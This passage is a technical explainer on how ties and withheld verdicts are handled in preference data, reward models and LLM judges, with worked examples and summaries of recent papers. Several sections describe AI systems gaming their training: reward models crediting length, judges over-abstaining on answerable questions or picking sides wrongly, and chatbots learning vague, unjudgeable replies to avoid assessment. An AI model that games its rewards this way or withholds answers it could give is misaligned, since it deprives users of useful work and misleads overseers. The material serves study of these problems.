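where σ is the logistic function. A gap of 0 gives 50% and a gap of 1 gives 73%. The training loss for one comparison is −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which falls as the chosen response's score rises above the other. If 75 of 100 annotators prefer A, the total loss is lowest where σ(d) = 0.75, so the fitted gap is log(75/25) = 1.10.

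Rao and Kupper added ties in 1967. In their model, annotators see the gap with some random error and name a winner only if what they see is larger than a threshold, log θ:

P(A) = σ(d − log θ), P(B) = σ(−d − log θ), P(tie) = 1 − P(A) − P(B).

If θ is 1, there are no ties and the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. A larger θ means that annotators need a bigger difference before they name a winner. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, use this model. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) covers both Rao and Kupper's model and a later one by Davidson, in which

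P(A) = exp(d/2) / (exp(d/2) + exp(−d/2) + ν), P(tie) = ν / (exp(d/2) + exp(−d/2) + ν),

and ν controls how common ties are. In Davidson's model the ratio of wins to losses is exp(d), whatever the value of ν.

To train with either model, the team replaces the loss with the negative log-probability of the annotator's answer. For a tie, this is −log P(tie), which is lowest at d = 0, so each tie pulls the two scores together.

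Both models imply that ties are most common between responses of similar quality. Data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two chatbots, fit that pattern. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports a median tie rate of 21.1% for pairs of chatbots with similar win rates, and lower tie rates for pairs with larger gaps.

### One pair, four estimates

Suppose the medicine company asks 100 annotators which of two replies is more helpful to the user with high blood pressure. Reply A is the paracetamol reply, and reply B says only that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure. A gets 45 votes and B gets 15, while 40 annotators call it a tie. (A real project would collect one or a few labels per pair, and the reward model would pick up shares like these from many similar pairs.)

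| Treatment of the 40 ties | Calculation | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | log(45/15) | 1.10 |
| Split them by coin flip | log(65/35) | 0.62 |
| Rao and Kupper | Solve σ(d − log θ) = 0.45 and σ(−d − log θ) = 0.15 | 0.77, with θ = 2.63 |
| Davidson | log(45/15), with ν = 1.54 | 1.10 |

Dropping the ties estimates how strongly annotators who named a winner favour A. Splitting them estimates how strongly annotators would favour A if everyone had to choose and the undecided picked at random. Counting each tie as half a vote for each side, or giving it a soft label of 0.5, also produces 0.62.

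Rao and Kupper's figure lies between the two because their model treats ties as evidence of a small gap, but not as votes for B. Under their threshold, a small real advantage produces a lopsided count among decisive votes, since few annotators misperceive the gap badly enough to choose B. On a single pair, Davidson's model uses the ties only to estimate ν, so the estimated gap is the same as if the ties were dropped. Ties can still affect the gap when many pairs share one ν, because a pair with an unusually high tie rate then gets a smaller estimated gap.

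The company can't tell from the 100 answers which model is right, because each model has two free parameters and fits the three shares exactly. A second pair doesn't help much. If A wins 70% of the time on another pair and the tie parameter stays the same, Rao and Kupper's model predicts about 24% ties and 6% losses, while Davidson's predicts 26% and 4%. The company would need around a thousand comparisons of that pair to tell the models apart.

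The size of the gap matters because the developers train the chatbot on the scores. In the usual version of that training, the best possible chatbot multiplies its original odds of giving A rather than B by exp(d/β), where d is the gap and β sets how closely the chatbot must stay to its earlier behaviour. With β at 1, the odds are multiplied by 1.9 for a gap of 0.62, by 2.2 for 0.77 and by 3 for 1.10.

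But developers can adjust β to offset a treatment that shrinks every gap in the same proportion. For a pair with 70 wins, 24 ties and 6 losses, the estimates are 2.46 if the company drops the ties, 1.52 if it splits them and 1.80 under Rao and Kupper's model. Each is between 2.2 and 2.5 times the same treatment's estimate for the first pair, so the choice of treatment mostly rescales the estimates.

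The choice matters more when annotators' thresholds differ between topics. Suppose two pairs both have a true gap of 0.77, but annotators never call ties on tone and behave as if θ were 5 on drug interactions. If the company splits the ties, it will estimate 0.77 for the tone pair and 0.44 for the drug-interaction pair. The reward model then learns to give less weight to differences in medical content, and no single value of β corrects that.

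### What happens when annotators have to break ties

Most preference datasets contain no ties because annotators had to pick a winner. Liu and colleagues prove what this does if annotators really follow Rao and Kupper's model and break ties at random. Bradley-Terry training then arrives at

d̂ = d + log[(2θ + (1 + θ²) exp(−d)) / (1 + θ² + 2θ exp(−d))],

where d is the true gap and d̂ is the estimate. The added term always has the opposite sign to d, so the estimate is too small. In the example, with θ at 2.63, the term is −0.15, which turns 0.77 into 0.62. More data doesn't remove the bias, but it can't exceed log((1 + θ²)/(2θ)), which is 0.41 here and 0.96 when θ is 5.

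This result applies to forced ties. Dropping ties causes the opposite error under the same assumptions, raising 0.77 to 1.10. If the two responses are exactly equal, neither forcing nor dropping ties causes bias.

The proof also assumes that annotators break ties evenly. LLM judges are at least inconsistent when they have to choose between similar responses. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, by having them score responses on a ten-point scale and also compare them in pairs. The two responses' scores differed by an average of only 0.19 points for one model and 0.36 for the other, yet both models picked winners. On many questions with nearly equal scores, the winner often changed when the researchers repeated the comparison.

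An inconsistent judge can still lean one way on average. Suppose the 40 undecided annotators pick the longer reply three times out of four. A then gets 75 votes and an estimated gap of 1.10 if it is the longer reply, but only 55 votes and a gap of 0.20 if B is longer. The reward model will learn from these votes that people prefer longer replies.

### Whether modelling ties improves training

Liu and colleagues tested their ideas with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the chatbot's own probabilities to favour the chosen responses, without a separate reward model. They first tried to correct the bias in an Anthropic dataset that has no ties. With θ set to 5, the correction raised a very small language model's accuracy at picking the annotators' preferred response from 53% to 60%. They chose 5 by comparing several values on the same test data, so 60% is probably a little high.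 A larger model trained with that setting beat an uncorrected version in 56% of decided comparisons according to one LLM judge and 54% according to another.

The correction depends on θ, but a forced dataset contains no information about θ, since 65% of votes for A is compatible with a gap of 0.62 if θ is 1 and about 1.06 if θ is 5. The algorithm as printed also seems to apply the correction backwards, because it fits the corrected gap to the forced labels and leaves the model's own gap smaller. For the paracetamol pair it would end at 0.50, further from 0.77 than the uncorrected 0.62. If the researchers ran it that way, the improvement came from something else, perhaps from keeping the model closer to where it started.

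Their other experiment used actual ties, labelled by LLMs. One LLM labelled 847 of the dataset's more than 160,000 pairs as ties, and another labelled 3,553. Both figures are far below what θ = 5 implies, since annotators with that threshold would call two thirds of evenly matched pairs ties. Because so few ties would hardly have changed training on the full dataset, Liu and colleagues trained on subsets with increasing shares of ties. The tie-aware version won more often as the share grew, and clearly won when the training set contained only ties. The ties-only comparison favours it, because ordinary DPO then has only arbitrary winners to learn from. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no human-labelled ties to test.

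*When Labelers Stay Silent*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), presents a method that lets a labeller declare a tie when the difference between two responses is too small for that labeller to detect. The method sorts the ties into "both good" and "both bad", then uses training objectives that push the chatbot towards high-reward responses and limit updates based on unreliable comparisons. The paper reports that small models that could declare ties supervised chatbots better than human experts or large models that had to pick a winner, and that the method beat the strongest available alternatives on several benchmarks. It concludes that respecting the limits of a labeller matters more than using a more capable one.

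The comparison doesn't fully support that conclusion. The small models had an option that the experts lacked, so the result doesn't show how well experts would do with it. The method also distinguishes "both good" from "both bad" instead of using a single tie label, and that extra information might account for some of the gain.

Giving doubtful comparisons less weight may help even without ties. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) builds on a method in which a small LLM learns from some human comparisons and then labels the rest. Weighting each label by the LLM's confidence gave better results than training on human labels for everything, though the researchers tested this only with small models. With this weighting, a pair on which the LLM is 51% sure has almost no influence, much as if the researchers had dropped it.

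In July 2026, another test found no consistent benefit from keeping ties. In *RENEW*, Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) used preferences to train world models, which predict what happens next in an environment, on small grid games. A program compared two predicted moves and preferred the one closer to the truth. When both were equally far off, the researchers either excluded the pair or labelled it 0.5. They used 10,000 labels and repeated each run five times.

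| Game | How the researchers chose pairs | Error, ties excluded | Error, ties at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Evenly | 0.023 ± 0.002 | 0.021 ± 0.001 |
| Maze | Where the model was unsure | 0.022 ± 0.002 | 0.022 ± 0.001 |
| Sliding tiles | Evenly | 1.26 ± 0.03 | 1.27 ± 0.02 |
| Sliding tiles | Where the model was unsure | 1.32 ± 0.07 | 1.27 ± 0.07 |
| Sokoban (box-pushing) | Evenly | 0.115 ± 0.025 | 0.086 ± 0.018 |
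| Sokoban (box-pushing) | Where the model was unsure | 0.078 ± 0.020 | 0.085 ± 0.025 |

Most of these differences are within the margins of error. Bhamidipaty and colleagues kept excluding ties by default and concluded that their method isn't sensitive to the choice.

This is only weak evidence against *When Labelers Stay Silent*, since the two tests compared different things. The program knew exactly when two moves were equally wrong and never had to guess a winner, so its test compared two reasonable treatments of ties and did not measure the effect of forced guesses. The test also used models trained to predict moves rather than models trained on human judgments of text quality. The result does suggest that a team with reliable tie labels may lose little by taking the simpler option. But nobody seems to have run the test that would settle the matter for chatbots, which is to have the same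 human annotators label the same pairs with and without a tie option, then train a model on each set.

### What dropping ties costs

Dropping ties can remove most of a dataset. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) had four LLMs answer 100 questions about criminal law in Victoria, Australia. Each LLM answered each question six times, using a different set of retrieved documents each time. Every set of four answers makes six pairs, which gave 3,600 comparisons in total. The researchers kept 1,220 of them (34%) and discarded the rest as ties.

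The ties came from a rule applied to an LLM's labels. If the documents contained the evidence needed, the rule compared two answers on whether they attempted the question, then on whether the documents supported them, then on correctness and completeness, and stopped at the first difference. If the documents lacked the evidence, the rule considered only whether each answer abstained. Among four answers, at most four of the six pairs can differ on that criterion, so at least a third of those comparisons had to be ties. Two invented answers tied even if one was far more misleading.

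Franzone and colleagues lost little money by discarding ties, because a computer made the comparisons. A company that paid people £1 per pair to compare all 3,600 pairs and then discarded the ties would pay about £2.95 for each comparison it kept.

As a check, they also rebuilt the preferences from the labels of independent LLM judges. Of the original preferences, 91.7% kept their direction, only 1.2% reversed, and the remaining 7% presumably became ties. So the judges rarely disagreed about which answer was better, and more often about whether there was a difference, like the judges in Huang's study of moral dilemmas.

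Large developers deliberately drop close pairs. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* quotes Meta's report on Llama 3, whose developers trained with DPO only on pairs where annotators labelled the chosen response "better" or "significantly better", and discarded pairs with similar responses. The developers of Qwen2 generated several responses to a prompt and had a reward model pick the best and the worst. The paper calls discarding close pairs wasteful when the judgements were expensive, and quotes a similar complaint from Rao and Kupper in 1967.

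Discarding ties loses little if the developer only wants to know which response is better. For the paracetamol pair, the estimate without ties is 1.10 with a standard error of 0.30, which is 3.7 standard errors above zero. Rao and Kupper's estimate, which includes the ties, is 0.77 with a standard error of 0.20, which is 3.8 standard errors above zero. The forty ties add almost no evidence that A is better, and mostly add information about how much better it is.

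Ties can also help a reward model learn which features to ignore. Better answers are often longer, so a reward model trained on clear winners may come to reward length itself. In *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026) argue that this happens with every feature that correlates with quality in the training data, even with correct labels and unlimited data. They propose adding pairs of equally good answers, labelled at random or in both directions, and leaving the loss unchanged.

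Suppose a reward model gives one extra point for every 100 words. For two equally good replies, one of them 100 words longer, it predicts that 73% of people will prefer the longer one. If the labels are evenly split, the average loss is 0.81, compared with 0.69 if the model gave no credit for length. Training on such ties reduces the credit for length, and a team that drops them loses this correction.

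This use of random labels doesn't conflict with the bias that Liu and colleagues found. That bias arises when some annotators miss a real gap in quality, and it disappears when the gap is zero. A team that adds tied pairs should therefore check that the responses are equally good, rather than include every pair on which someone hesitated.

The forum post *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* describes an experiment in which a small Llama model chose between two hotels for a user. In the comments, one of the researchers agreed with a commenter that if annotators can only judge whether a response looks good after careful inspection, their ties will stop the model from rewarding features that impress a hasty reader, but not features that fool a careful one. An October 2026 follow-up, *Selective Tie Learning*, assumes that a team lacks the resources to train on every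 tie and selects those that most affect the model's reliance on such features.

### Graded labels

A team can also offer more than three answers and turn each into a number, which is called **ordinal feedback**. On a five-point scale, "A much better" becomes 1, "A slightly better" 0.75, a tie 0.5, and so on down to 0. The loss is cross-entropy, with the annotator's number as the soft label y and σ(d) as the predicted probability. The average loss depends only on the average of y, so graded labels lead to the same fitted gap as forced choice if their average equals the share of people who would pick A if forced. Under that condition, graded labels are also less noisy.

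For the paracetamol pair, labels of 1, 0.5 and 0 from 100 people average 0.65, with a standard error of 3.6 percentage points. Forced labels from 100 people who break ties at random have the same average but a standard error of 4.8 points. The company would need about 178 forced labels to match the precision of 100 labels from people who can declare a tie. Among labels between 0 and 1 with the same average, those that can only be 0 or 1 vary the most, and noisier labels make it easier for a reward model to fit the noise. Proponents of ordinal feedback report that finer labels produced better reward models on both familiar and unfamiliar data, and that including some ties helped.

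The condition about averages is the weak point. An annotator who says "slightly better" may mean that nearly everyone would prefer A, though only by a little. The right number is then close to 1, and 0.75 is too low. The company can check by giving 200 "slightly better" pairs to other annotators under forced choice. If 90% of their choices match the original preference, it should replace 0.75 with 0.9.

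Ordinal feedback also gives the paracetamol pair a gap of 0.62, which Liu and colleagues call biased. The ordinal view treats the gap as a prediction of what people would choose if they had to, so 0.62 is right, while Rao and Kupper treat it as the difference that people perceive with some error, so 0.62 is too low. A team can use either approach if its reward model will only rank responses, but it needs to model the threshold if it wants the size of the gap to mean the same thing across topics.

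### Ties, divided annotators and missing verdicts

Training treats a tie and a divided vote alike unless the team separates them. Suppose ten annotators label two pairs. On the first, eight call it a tie, one prefers A and one prefers B. On the second, five prefer A and five prefer B. Bradley-Terry training gives both pairs a reward gap of 0, whether the team drops the ties or counts each as half a win for each response. Rao and Kupper's model also gives both a gap of 0, although it would need a tie parameter θ of 9 to fit the first pair and 1 to fit the second. If all pairs share one θ, the model cannot represent the difference.

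*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) distinguishes indifference, where annotators agree that two answers are tied, from polarised votes, which it treats as a sign that people are weighing competing values. In one of its examples, a user asked for five blue cocktail recipes. One annotator preferred the answer that went straight to the recipes, and another preferred the one that opened with a friendly introduction. Training towards a gap of 0 between the two answers' rewards teaches the chatbot that either style will do, although each would disappoint some users.

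Zhang and colleagues traced most of the disagreements they examined to underspecified requests and differences in stylistic taste, and they dispute the usual assumption in reward modelling that disagreement is simple noise. Collecting more labels would give a better estimate of a noisy preference, but an underspecified request needs clarifying, and a difference in taste may call for separate scores for different groups of users.

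A trained reward model's scores can't separate ties from unassigned pairs. Liu and colleagues looked for likely ties in the Anthropic dataset by finding pairs whose two responses had an average score gap near zero across ten reward models. In one pair, both responses just asked a user who wanted a running routine what kind they had in mind, so a tie is plausible. Another pair compared a list of themes in *Oliver Twist* with a paragraph about homelessness. That could be a tie between two weak answers, or it could reflect readers who wanted different things.

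An unassigned pair, on which annotators gave no verdict, needs different treatment from a tie. Suppose 20 of the 40 annotators who named no winner on the paracetamol pair judged the replies equally helpful, and the other 20 said they didn't know enough about the medicines. The company should leave the second group out of this calculation because their answers give no information about the size of the gap between the replies.

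| How the company counts the 40 | Rao and Kupper | Ties split evenly | Ties dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 as ties | 0.77 | 0.62 | 1.10 |
| 20 as ties, 20 left out | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.10 |

Leaving out the annotators who didn't know enough is safe only if they would have voted like the others. If most of them would have preferred the more cautious reply, B, every figure in the table overstates A's lead. The company can check by asking a pharmacist to compare a sample of the pairs those annotators skipped.

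A pair that nobody can judge should stay out of the loss. Labelling it 0.5 would train the reward model to score the two responses equally, even though one may contain a dangerous dose that the annotators didn't recognise.

### Postponing the decision

A team can put off choosing between these treatments until after training. For PRM800K, a dataset that OpenAI released in 2023, annotators marked each step of worked solutions to maths problems as positive, negative or neutral, using "neutral" for ambiguous steps, such as valid but unhelpful ones. A reward model trained on the three labels predicts a probability for each, so its users can then decide whether a neutral step counts as good or bad.

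Suppose a solution has three steps and its score is the product of the chances that each step is good. The model gives the first two steps a 98% and 95% chance of being positive, and gives the last step 40% for positive, 50% for neutral and 10% for negative. If neutral counts as good, the score is 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.84. If neutral counts as bad, it is 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.37. A tutoring service that wants clear explanations could count neutral as bad, and a program that only checks final answers could count it as good, without retraining the model.

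Comparisons allow less freedom, because the training loss determines how ties are treated, and changing that means retraining. The medicine company can still keep its options open until training by storing each answer as the annotator gave it, with "tie", "both good", "both bad" and "can't judge" as separate values. It can then train one reward model without the ties and another that models them, and have annotators compare the chatbots trained with each. If it had forced annotators to pick a winner for every pair, it would have to pay for new labels to make that comparison.

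## Letting a reward model or LLM judge withhold a verdict

Recording ties in the training data doesn't stop a finished reward model from ranking every pair. The model scores each response, and the one with the higher score ranks higher, however small the gap. An LLM judge that has to answer "A" or "B" also picks a winner for every pair. A team that wants either of them to withhold some verdicts can add that option to the judge's prompt, or measure the model's uncertainty and discard verdicts when it is above a threshold.

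A prompt can give an LLM judge the option to answer "tie" or "cannot assess". This works even if the medicine company reaches the judge through another firm's interface, but the company has to rely on the judge to use the option properly. A reward model that only returns scores can't be prompted this way, so it needs a threshold. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.2 between two scores means a 55% chance that annotators prefer the higher-scoring response. The company could withhold every verdict below 90%, which corresponds to a gap of 2.2. However, verdicts that the model scores at 90% may be correct much less often than that, so the company needs labelled pairs to set the threshold.

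### How SCOPE sets a threshold

*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) describes a way for LLM judges to withhold a verdict when comparing two responses. The user sets a tolerable error rate, α, and the method finds the threshold for withholding.

1. The judge compares each pair twice, once with response A shown first and once with B first. Each time, the method reads off the probability that the model gives to preferring A.
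2. It averages the two probabilities to get p̄. The verdict is A if p̄ is above 0.5 and B if it is below.
3. It converts p̄ into an uncertainty score, s = −[p̄ log p̄ + (1 − p̄) log(1 − p̄)]. This is 0 for a certain judge and reaches its maximum of 0.69 when p̄ is 0.5.
4. Using pairs on which people have already stated a preference, it finds the largest threshold that keeps the errors among accepted verdicts within a limit.
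5. On new pairs, it accepts the verdict if s is at or below the threshold, and withholds it otherwise.

Judging in both orders exposes a judge that favours whichever response comes first. Suppose it gives A a 95% probability of being better when A comes first and 15% when A comes second. The average is 55% and s is 0.69, so the method will probably withhold the verdict. If the probabilities are instead 95% and 85%, the average is 90% and s falls to 0.33. A single comparison with A first would have given 95% in both cases.

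In step 4, the number of errors can be at most α times the number of accepted verdicts, minus 1. Subtracting 1 leaves a safety margin for the new pair. In this invented example, the company tolerates 10% errors and ranks 1,000 labelled pairs from most to least certain.

| Verdicts accepted | Errors among them | Errors allowed |
|---|---|---|
| The 400 most certain | 30 | 39 |
| The 500 most certain | 47 | 49 |
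| The 600 most certain | 66 | 59 |

The threshold will therefore accept somewhere between 500 and 600 verdicts. If no threshold passes, the method withholds everything.

Badshah and colleagues tested this on three sets of human preferences, with 2,000 pairs from each. They used half of each set to find the threshold and the other half to test it, and averaged the results over 1,000 random splits. When the judges had to rule on every pair, they disagreed with people on 12% to 27% of them. With α at 10%, the error rate among accepted verdicts was between 9.7% and 9.9% for every judge on every set, but coverage varied much more.

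| Judge | MT-Bench | RewardBench | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 25% | 59% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 50% | 89% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 50% | 98% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 54% | 94% | 58% |

Stricter limits are expensive. With α at 5%, the smallest judge kept 1.8% of its MT-Bench verdicts and the largest kept 7.2%.

The method accepted up to 2.4 times as many verdicts as a simpler one that also picked its threshold from labelled pairs. The gain must come from judging in both orders, because the simpler method used the probability from a single comparison and the safety margin can only reduce coverage. When the judges were asked to state their confidence in words, their answers were no better than guessing at separating correct verdicts from wrong ones. The chance that a correct verdict came with higher stated confidence than a wrong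 one was between 45% and 50%.

The error guarantee assumes that the labelled pairs and the new ones are exchangeable, meaning roughly that both are random draws from the same pool. The experiments ensure this by splitting one dataset at random, so they don't test what happens when the assumption fails. It fails in reward training because the chatbot's replies change in response to the judge, so a threshold the company sets in the first week may be wrong by the third.

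Exchangeability also can't be enough by itself, although the paper's theorem requires nothing else. Suppose a judge is wrong on 20% of pairs and its uncertainty scores are unrelated to its errors. In about 11% of calibration sets, its ten most certain verdicts will all be right by luck (0.8¹⁰), which is enough to pass the limit. The company then accepts some new verdicts, and 20% of them are wrong. So the method also needs scores that track errors. They did in the experiments, where a correct verdict had a lower uncertainty score than a wrong one 69% to 82% of the time.

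Even when the guarantee holds, it covers only the average error rate. Suppose 80% of the accepted verdicts concern tone and the other 20% concern drug interactions. If 5% of the tone verdicts and 25% of the drug interaction verdicts are wrong, the overall error rate is 9%, which passes. The company should therefore check each important topic separately.

Badshah and colleagues removed every tied pair before testing, which is the most serious gap for borderline cases. Their results show that a judge can withhold verdicts it would probably get wrong, but not that it withholds verdicts where people see no winner. A company could keep the tied pairs in the calibration set and count any verdict on them as an error. The threshold would then account for ties, though coverage would fall. The method also needs the model's probabilities, which some providers don't offer.

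### Judges that pick a side when they shouldn't

An explicit option to withhold a verdict helps only if the judge chooses it. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) tested this with LLM judges that checked claims against evidence and could answer "supports", "refutes", "conflicting" or "not enough information". "Conflicting" resembles the medicine company's "The rule fits both" button, and "not enough information" resembles its "I can't judge this" button.

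One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia. The evidence contradicted this for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. The dataset labelled the claim "conflicting", but a panel of three judges answered "refutes" with an average confidence of 0.96, so the verdict would have passed a confidence threshold.

The panel picked a side on 28 of the 150 claims labelled "conflicting" (18.7%) and on 6 of the 35 labelled as lacking evidence (17%). Four newer models, judging individually, picked a side on 21.3% to 48.0% of the conflicting claims. The prompt discouraged this by listing four conditions for "conflicting", telling the judges not to collapse such cases into "refutes", and giving three worked examples that all ended in "conflicting". When Xu replaced it with a neutral prompt that only named the four labels, the rates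 rose to between 59% and 64%.

The judges often seem able to detect the conflict. In a separate conversation, Xu asked them whether the evidence was materially two-sided. The two judges that gave usable answers said it was in about two thirds of the cases where they had wrongly picked a side, and in under 12% of the cases where they had rightly picked one. A team could therefore ask the judge separately, "Could a careful colleague give either label?" Having judges break down the claim before ruling reduced the errors for three of the four newer models, but partly because the models began to call one-sided evidence conflicting.

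These rates depend on the dataset's labels. Its creators measured agreement across all four labels but not for "conflicting" alone, and Xu started an independent check of those labels but did not finish it. Picking a side may therefore have been reasonable in some of the cases counted as errors.

*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) reports the same habit in models asked about other people's preferences. For example, if a patient prefers paracetamol to both ibuprofen and aspirin, we can't infer whether she prefers ibuprofen to aspirin. Four models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did much worse on such questions than on questions with a definite answer, and in several settings they almost never said that the answer was unknown.

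The four models filled in the missing information with an assumption, usually without mentioning it. When they had to say which of two bundles someone would prefer, they nearly always chose the one with the single best item, even if it contained only that item and the other contained 20. If a company uses such a model to judge which reply a user would prefer, the chatbot will learn from preferences that the user never expressed. Counting an answer as correct whenever the model stated its assumption hardly narrowed the gap in accuracy.

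### Judges that abstain when they could answer

Models can also overuse the option. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, asked three models 1,000 logic questions whose answers were all either true or false, first without and then with "Unknown" as a choice. The models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time, and accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points on average. When the option was removed again, the models correctly answered about 66% of the questions they had marked "Unknown".

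When Ling and colleagues replaced "Unknown" with an unrelated word such as "Triangular" or "Cerulean", the models chose the new word almost as often, and one model's output described "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. Adding "Unknown" to ordinary questions with four possible answers had little effect, so the problem may be worst for yes-or-no judgements like "advice" or "not advice".

The 66% overstates how often the models could identify the right label, because guessing between two labels is right half the time. If a model either identifies the right label or guesses at random, a score of 66% means that it identified about 32% of the labels and guessed the rest. On that assumption, the models could not identify the right label in roughly two thirds of the cases where they abstained.

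Asking the models why they abstained didn't help, because they attributed at least 94.6% of their abstentions to the question being unanswerable, although every question had an answer. The medicine company gives people separate buttons for cases the rule doesn't settle and cases they don't know enough to judge, but an LLM judge's choice between those buttons may be uninformative.

These models were answering logic questions, but extra caution has a downside in judges too. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, ran two tests on each of 102 benchmark items. In one, the judge compared a good answer with an exact copy and should have declared a tie. In the other, it compared the good answer with a worse one and should have picked the good one.

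Two judges never preferred one copy over the other with either a neutral or a strict prompt, so the strict prompt didn't improve the result on this test. It also reduced the share of good answers that they picked, from 82% to 59% for one judge and from 87% to 79% for the other.

Copies are an easy test, though. In an earlier experiment, Usami and colleagues used differently worded answers that met the same requirements. With an ordinary prompt, one of those two judges named a winner in 26% of comparisons. The strict prompt reduced this to zero, but the judge's rate of detecting a small real difference fell from 94% to 50%, and it called the rest ties.

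Most of that judge's false winners disappeared when the order of the answers changed. It compared each of 60 pairs in both orders and never picked the same answer both times. On 21 pairs it picked a winner in one order and declared a tie in the other, and on five it picked the answer in the same position both times. A company without access to a model's probabilities could therefore require the same answer to win in both orders before accepting a verdict. With another judge, this rule would have left 27 of the 60 pairs with a winner, but that judge may have noticed real differences, since the researchers had not confirmed that the answers were equally good.

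### Why the same option gets too little and too much use

Ling and colleagues measured abstention on questions that all had answers, so they could find only overuse of abstention. Xu measured underuse, on claims labelled in the dataset as having no right side. One judge can make both mistakes. Hosseini and colleagues found that offering "not enough information" as an option helped one model recognise undetermined comparisons but led another to choose it when the answer was determined.

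Whether an abstention is a mistake also depends on how much harm an error does. If a correct verdict earns a point and a wrong one loses a point, a judge that is right 66% of the time should answer. If the company tolerates an error rate of at most 10%, it should withhold most of that judge's verdicts.

Prompts can change how readily a judge abstains, how well it distinguishes borderline items from clear ones, or both. The invented figures below separate the two effects. The company gives each prompt 100 replies that it has agreed are borderline and 100 that are clear, then calculates

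d′ = z(share of borderline replies withheld) − z(share of clear replies withheld),

where z converts a share into the matching point on a normal curve. A higher d′ means that the judge separates the two groups better.

| Prompt | Borderline withheld | Clear withheld | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 30 | 3 | 1.36 |
| Strict, version 1 | 60 | 12 | 1.43 |
| Strict, version 2 | 60 | 30 | 0.78 |

Version 1 mainly makes the judge abstain more readily. Version 2 also makes it worse at telling the groups apart, although it identifies just as many borderline replies. With only 100 replies in each group, the gap between the first two values of d′ is far too small to distinguish from sampling noise.

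In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami and colleagues say their data can't rule out that a strict prompt made the judge worse at comparing answers as well as more cautious. Failing to find a difference in that ability wouldn't show that it was unchanged, which would take a test designed for the purpose. In Xu's experiment, a detailed definition of "conflicting" made judges pick a side less often on conflicting claims. They also applied the label to one-sided evidence less often than under the neutral prompt, so the definition seems to have improved their judgement as well. A team should therefore define the option with examples before it tries telling the judge to be careful.

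### What the trained model receives

A withheld verdict still affects training if the judge supplies the rewards. The company can leave the reply out, give it a neutral reward or send it to a person.

Suppose a good verdict is worth +1, a bad one −1 and a withheld one 0. If a reply gets a good verdict with probability p and otherwise a bad one, its expected reward is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. This is negative when p is below one half, so a reply that the judge can't assess gets a higher reward. For example, if plain answers about drug interactions get a good verdict 40% of the time, their average reward is −0.2. A vague answer that the judge never rules on gets 0, so training will push the chatbot towards vague answers. Borderline replies would then make up a growing share of what it writes, even though nobody prefers them.

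The 0 is also not always neutral, because many training methods compare a reply with others to the same prompt. One common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes replies with a positive result, called the advantage, more likely. The table shows this for eight replies to one prompt.

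| Verdicts on eight replies | Treatment of withheld | Good reply | Bad reply | Withheld reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 good, 5 bad, 2 withheld | Reward of 0 | +2.12 | −0.71 | +0.71 |
| 5 good, 1 bad, 2 withheld | Reward of 0 | +0.71 | −2.12 | −0.71 |
| 1 good, 5 bad, 2 withheld | Left out | +2.24 | −0.45 | No update |
| 5 good, 1 bad, 2 withheld | Left out | +0.45 | −2.24 | No update |

If a reply without a verdict earns a reward of 0, the chatbot learns to write unjudgeable replies to hard prompts and to avoid them on easy ones. Leaving these replies out of both the update and the group average removes that incentive. But nothing then discourages borderline replies either, so a chatbot that already writes many of them will probably continue.

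### When the chatbot is the one abstaining

The same arithmetic is useful when the model in training can answer "I don't know". If a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, a wrong guess scores no worse than abstaining. TruthRL, a 2025 training method, instead gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, so a model does best to abstain when its chance of being right is below one half. Here the judge can assess every response, and the developers want to teach the model to abstain. Using the same values when a judge withholds its verdict would teach the chatbot to avoid assessment.

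Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, revise TruthRL because they think its fixed reward of 0 for abstaining treats all questions as equally hard. The model writes several responses to each question, and p̂ is the share of correct ones among those that attempt an answer. They argue that abstaining should earn 1 − 2p̂, the loss it avoids minus the gain it gives up. This reward is +1 if every attempt fails, 0 if half succeed and −1 if all succeed.

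Putting this value straight into the reward can make the model learn less from correct responses. In a group with one correct response, five wrong ones and two abstentions, the reward for abstaining becomes 0.67, which raises the group average and cuts the correct response's advantage from 2.12 to 1.54. Pan and colleagues tried this version, and accuracy fell by 0.76 percentage points. TIAR therefore calculates the advantages with the original rewards, then adds 1 − 2p̂ to those of the abstentions only. In the example, the abstentions' advantages rise from 0.71 to 1.37 and the others don't change.

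The revision strengthens the incentive but doesn't change the success rate at which it reverses. TruthRL's abstentions already have a positive advantage when most attempts fail and a negative one when most succeed, as the table above shows, and TIAR's adjustment also changes sign when half succeed. Neither method helps if all eight responses abstain, because they all get the same reward and there is no difference to train on.

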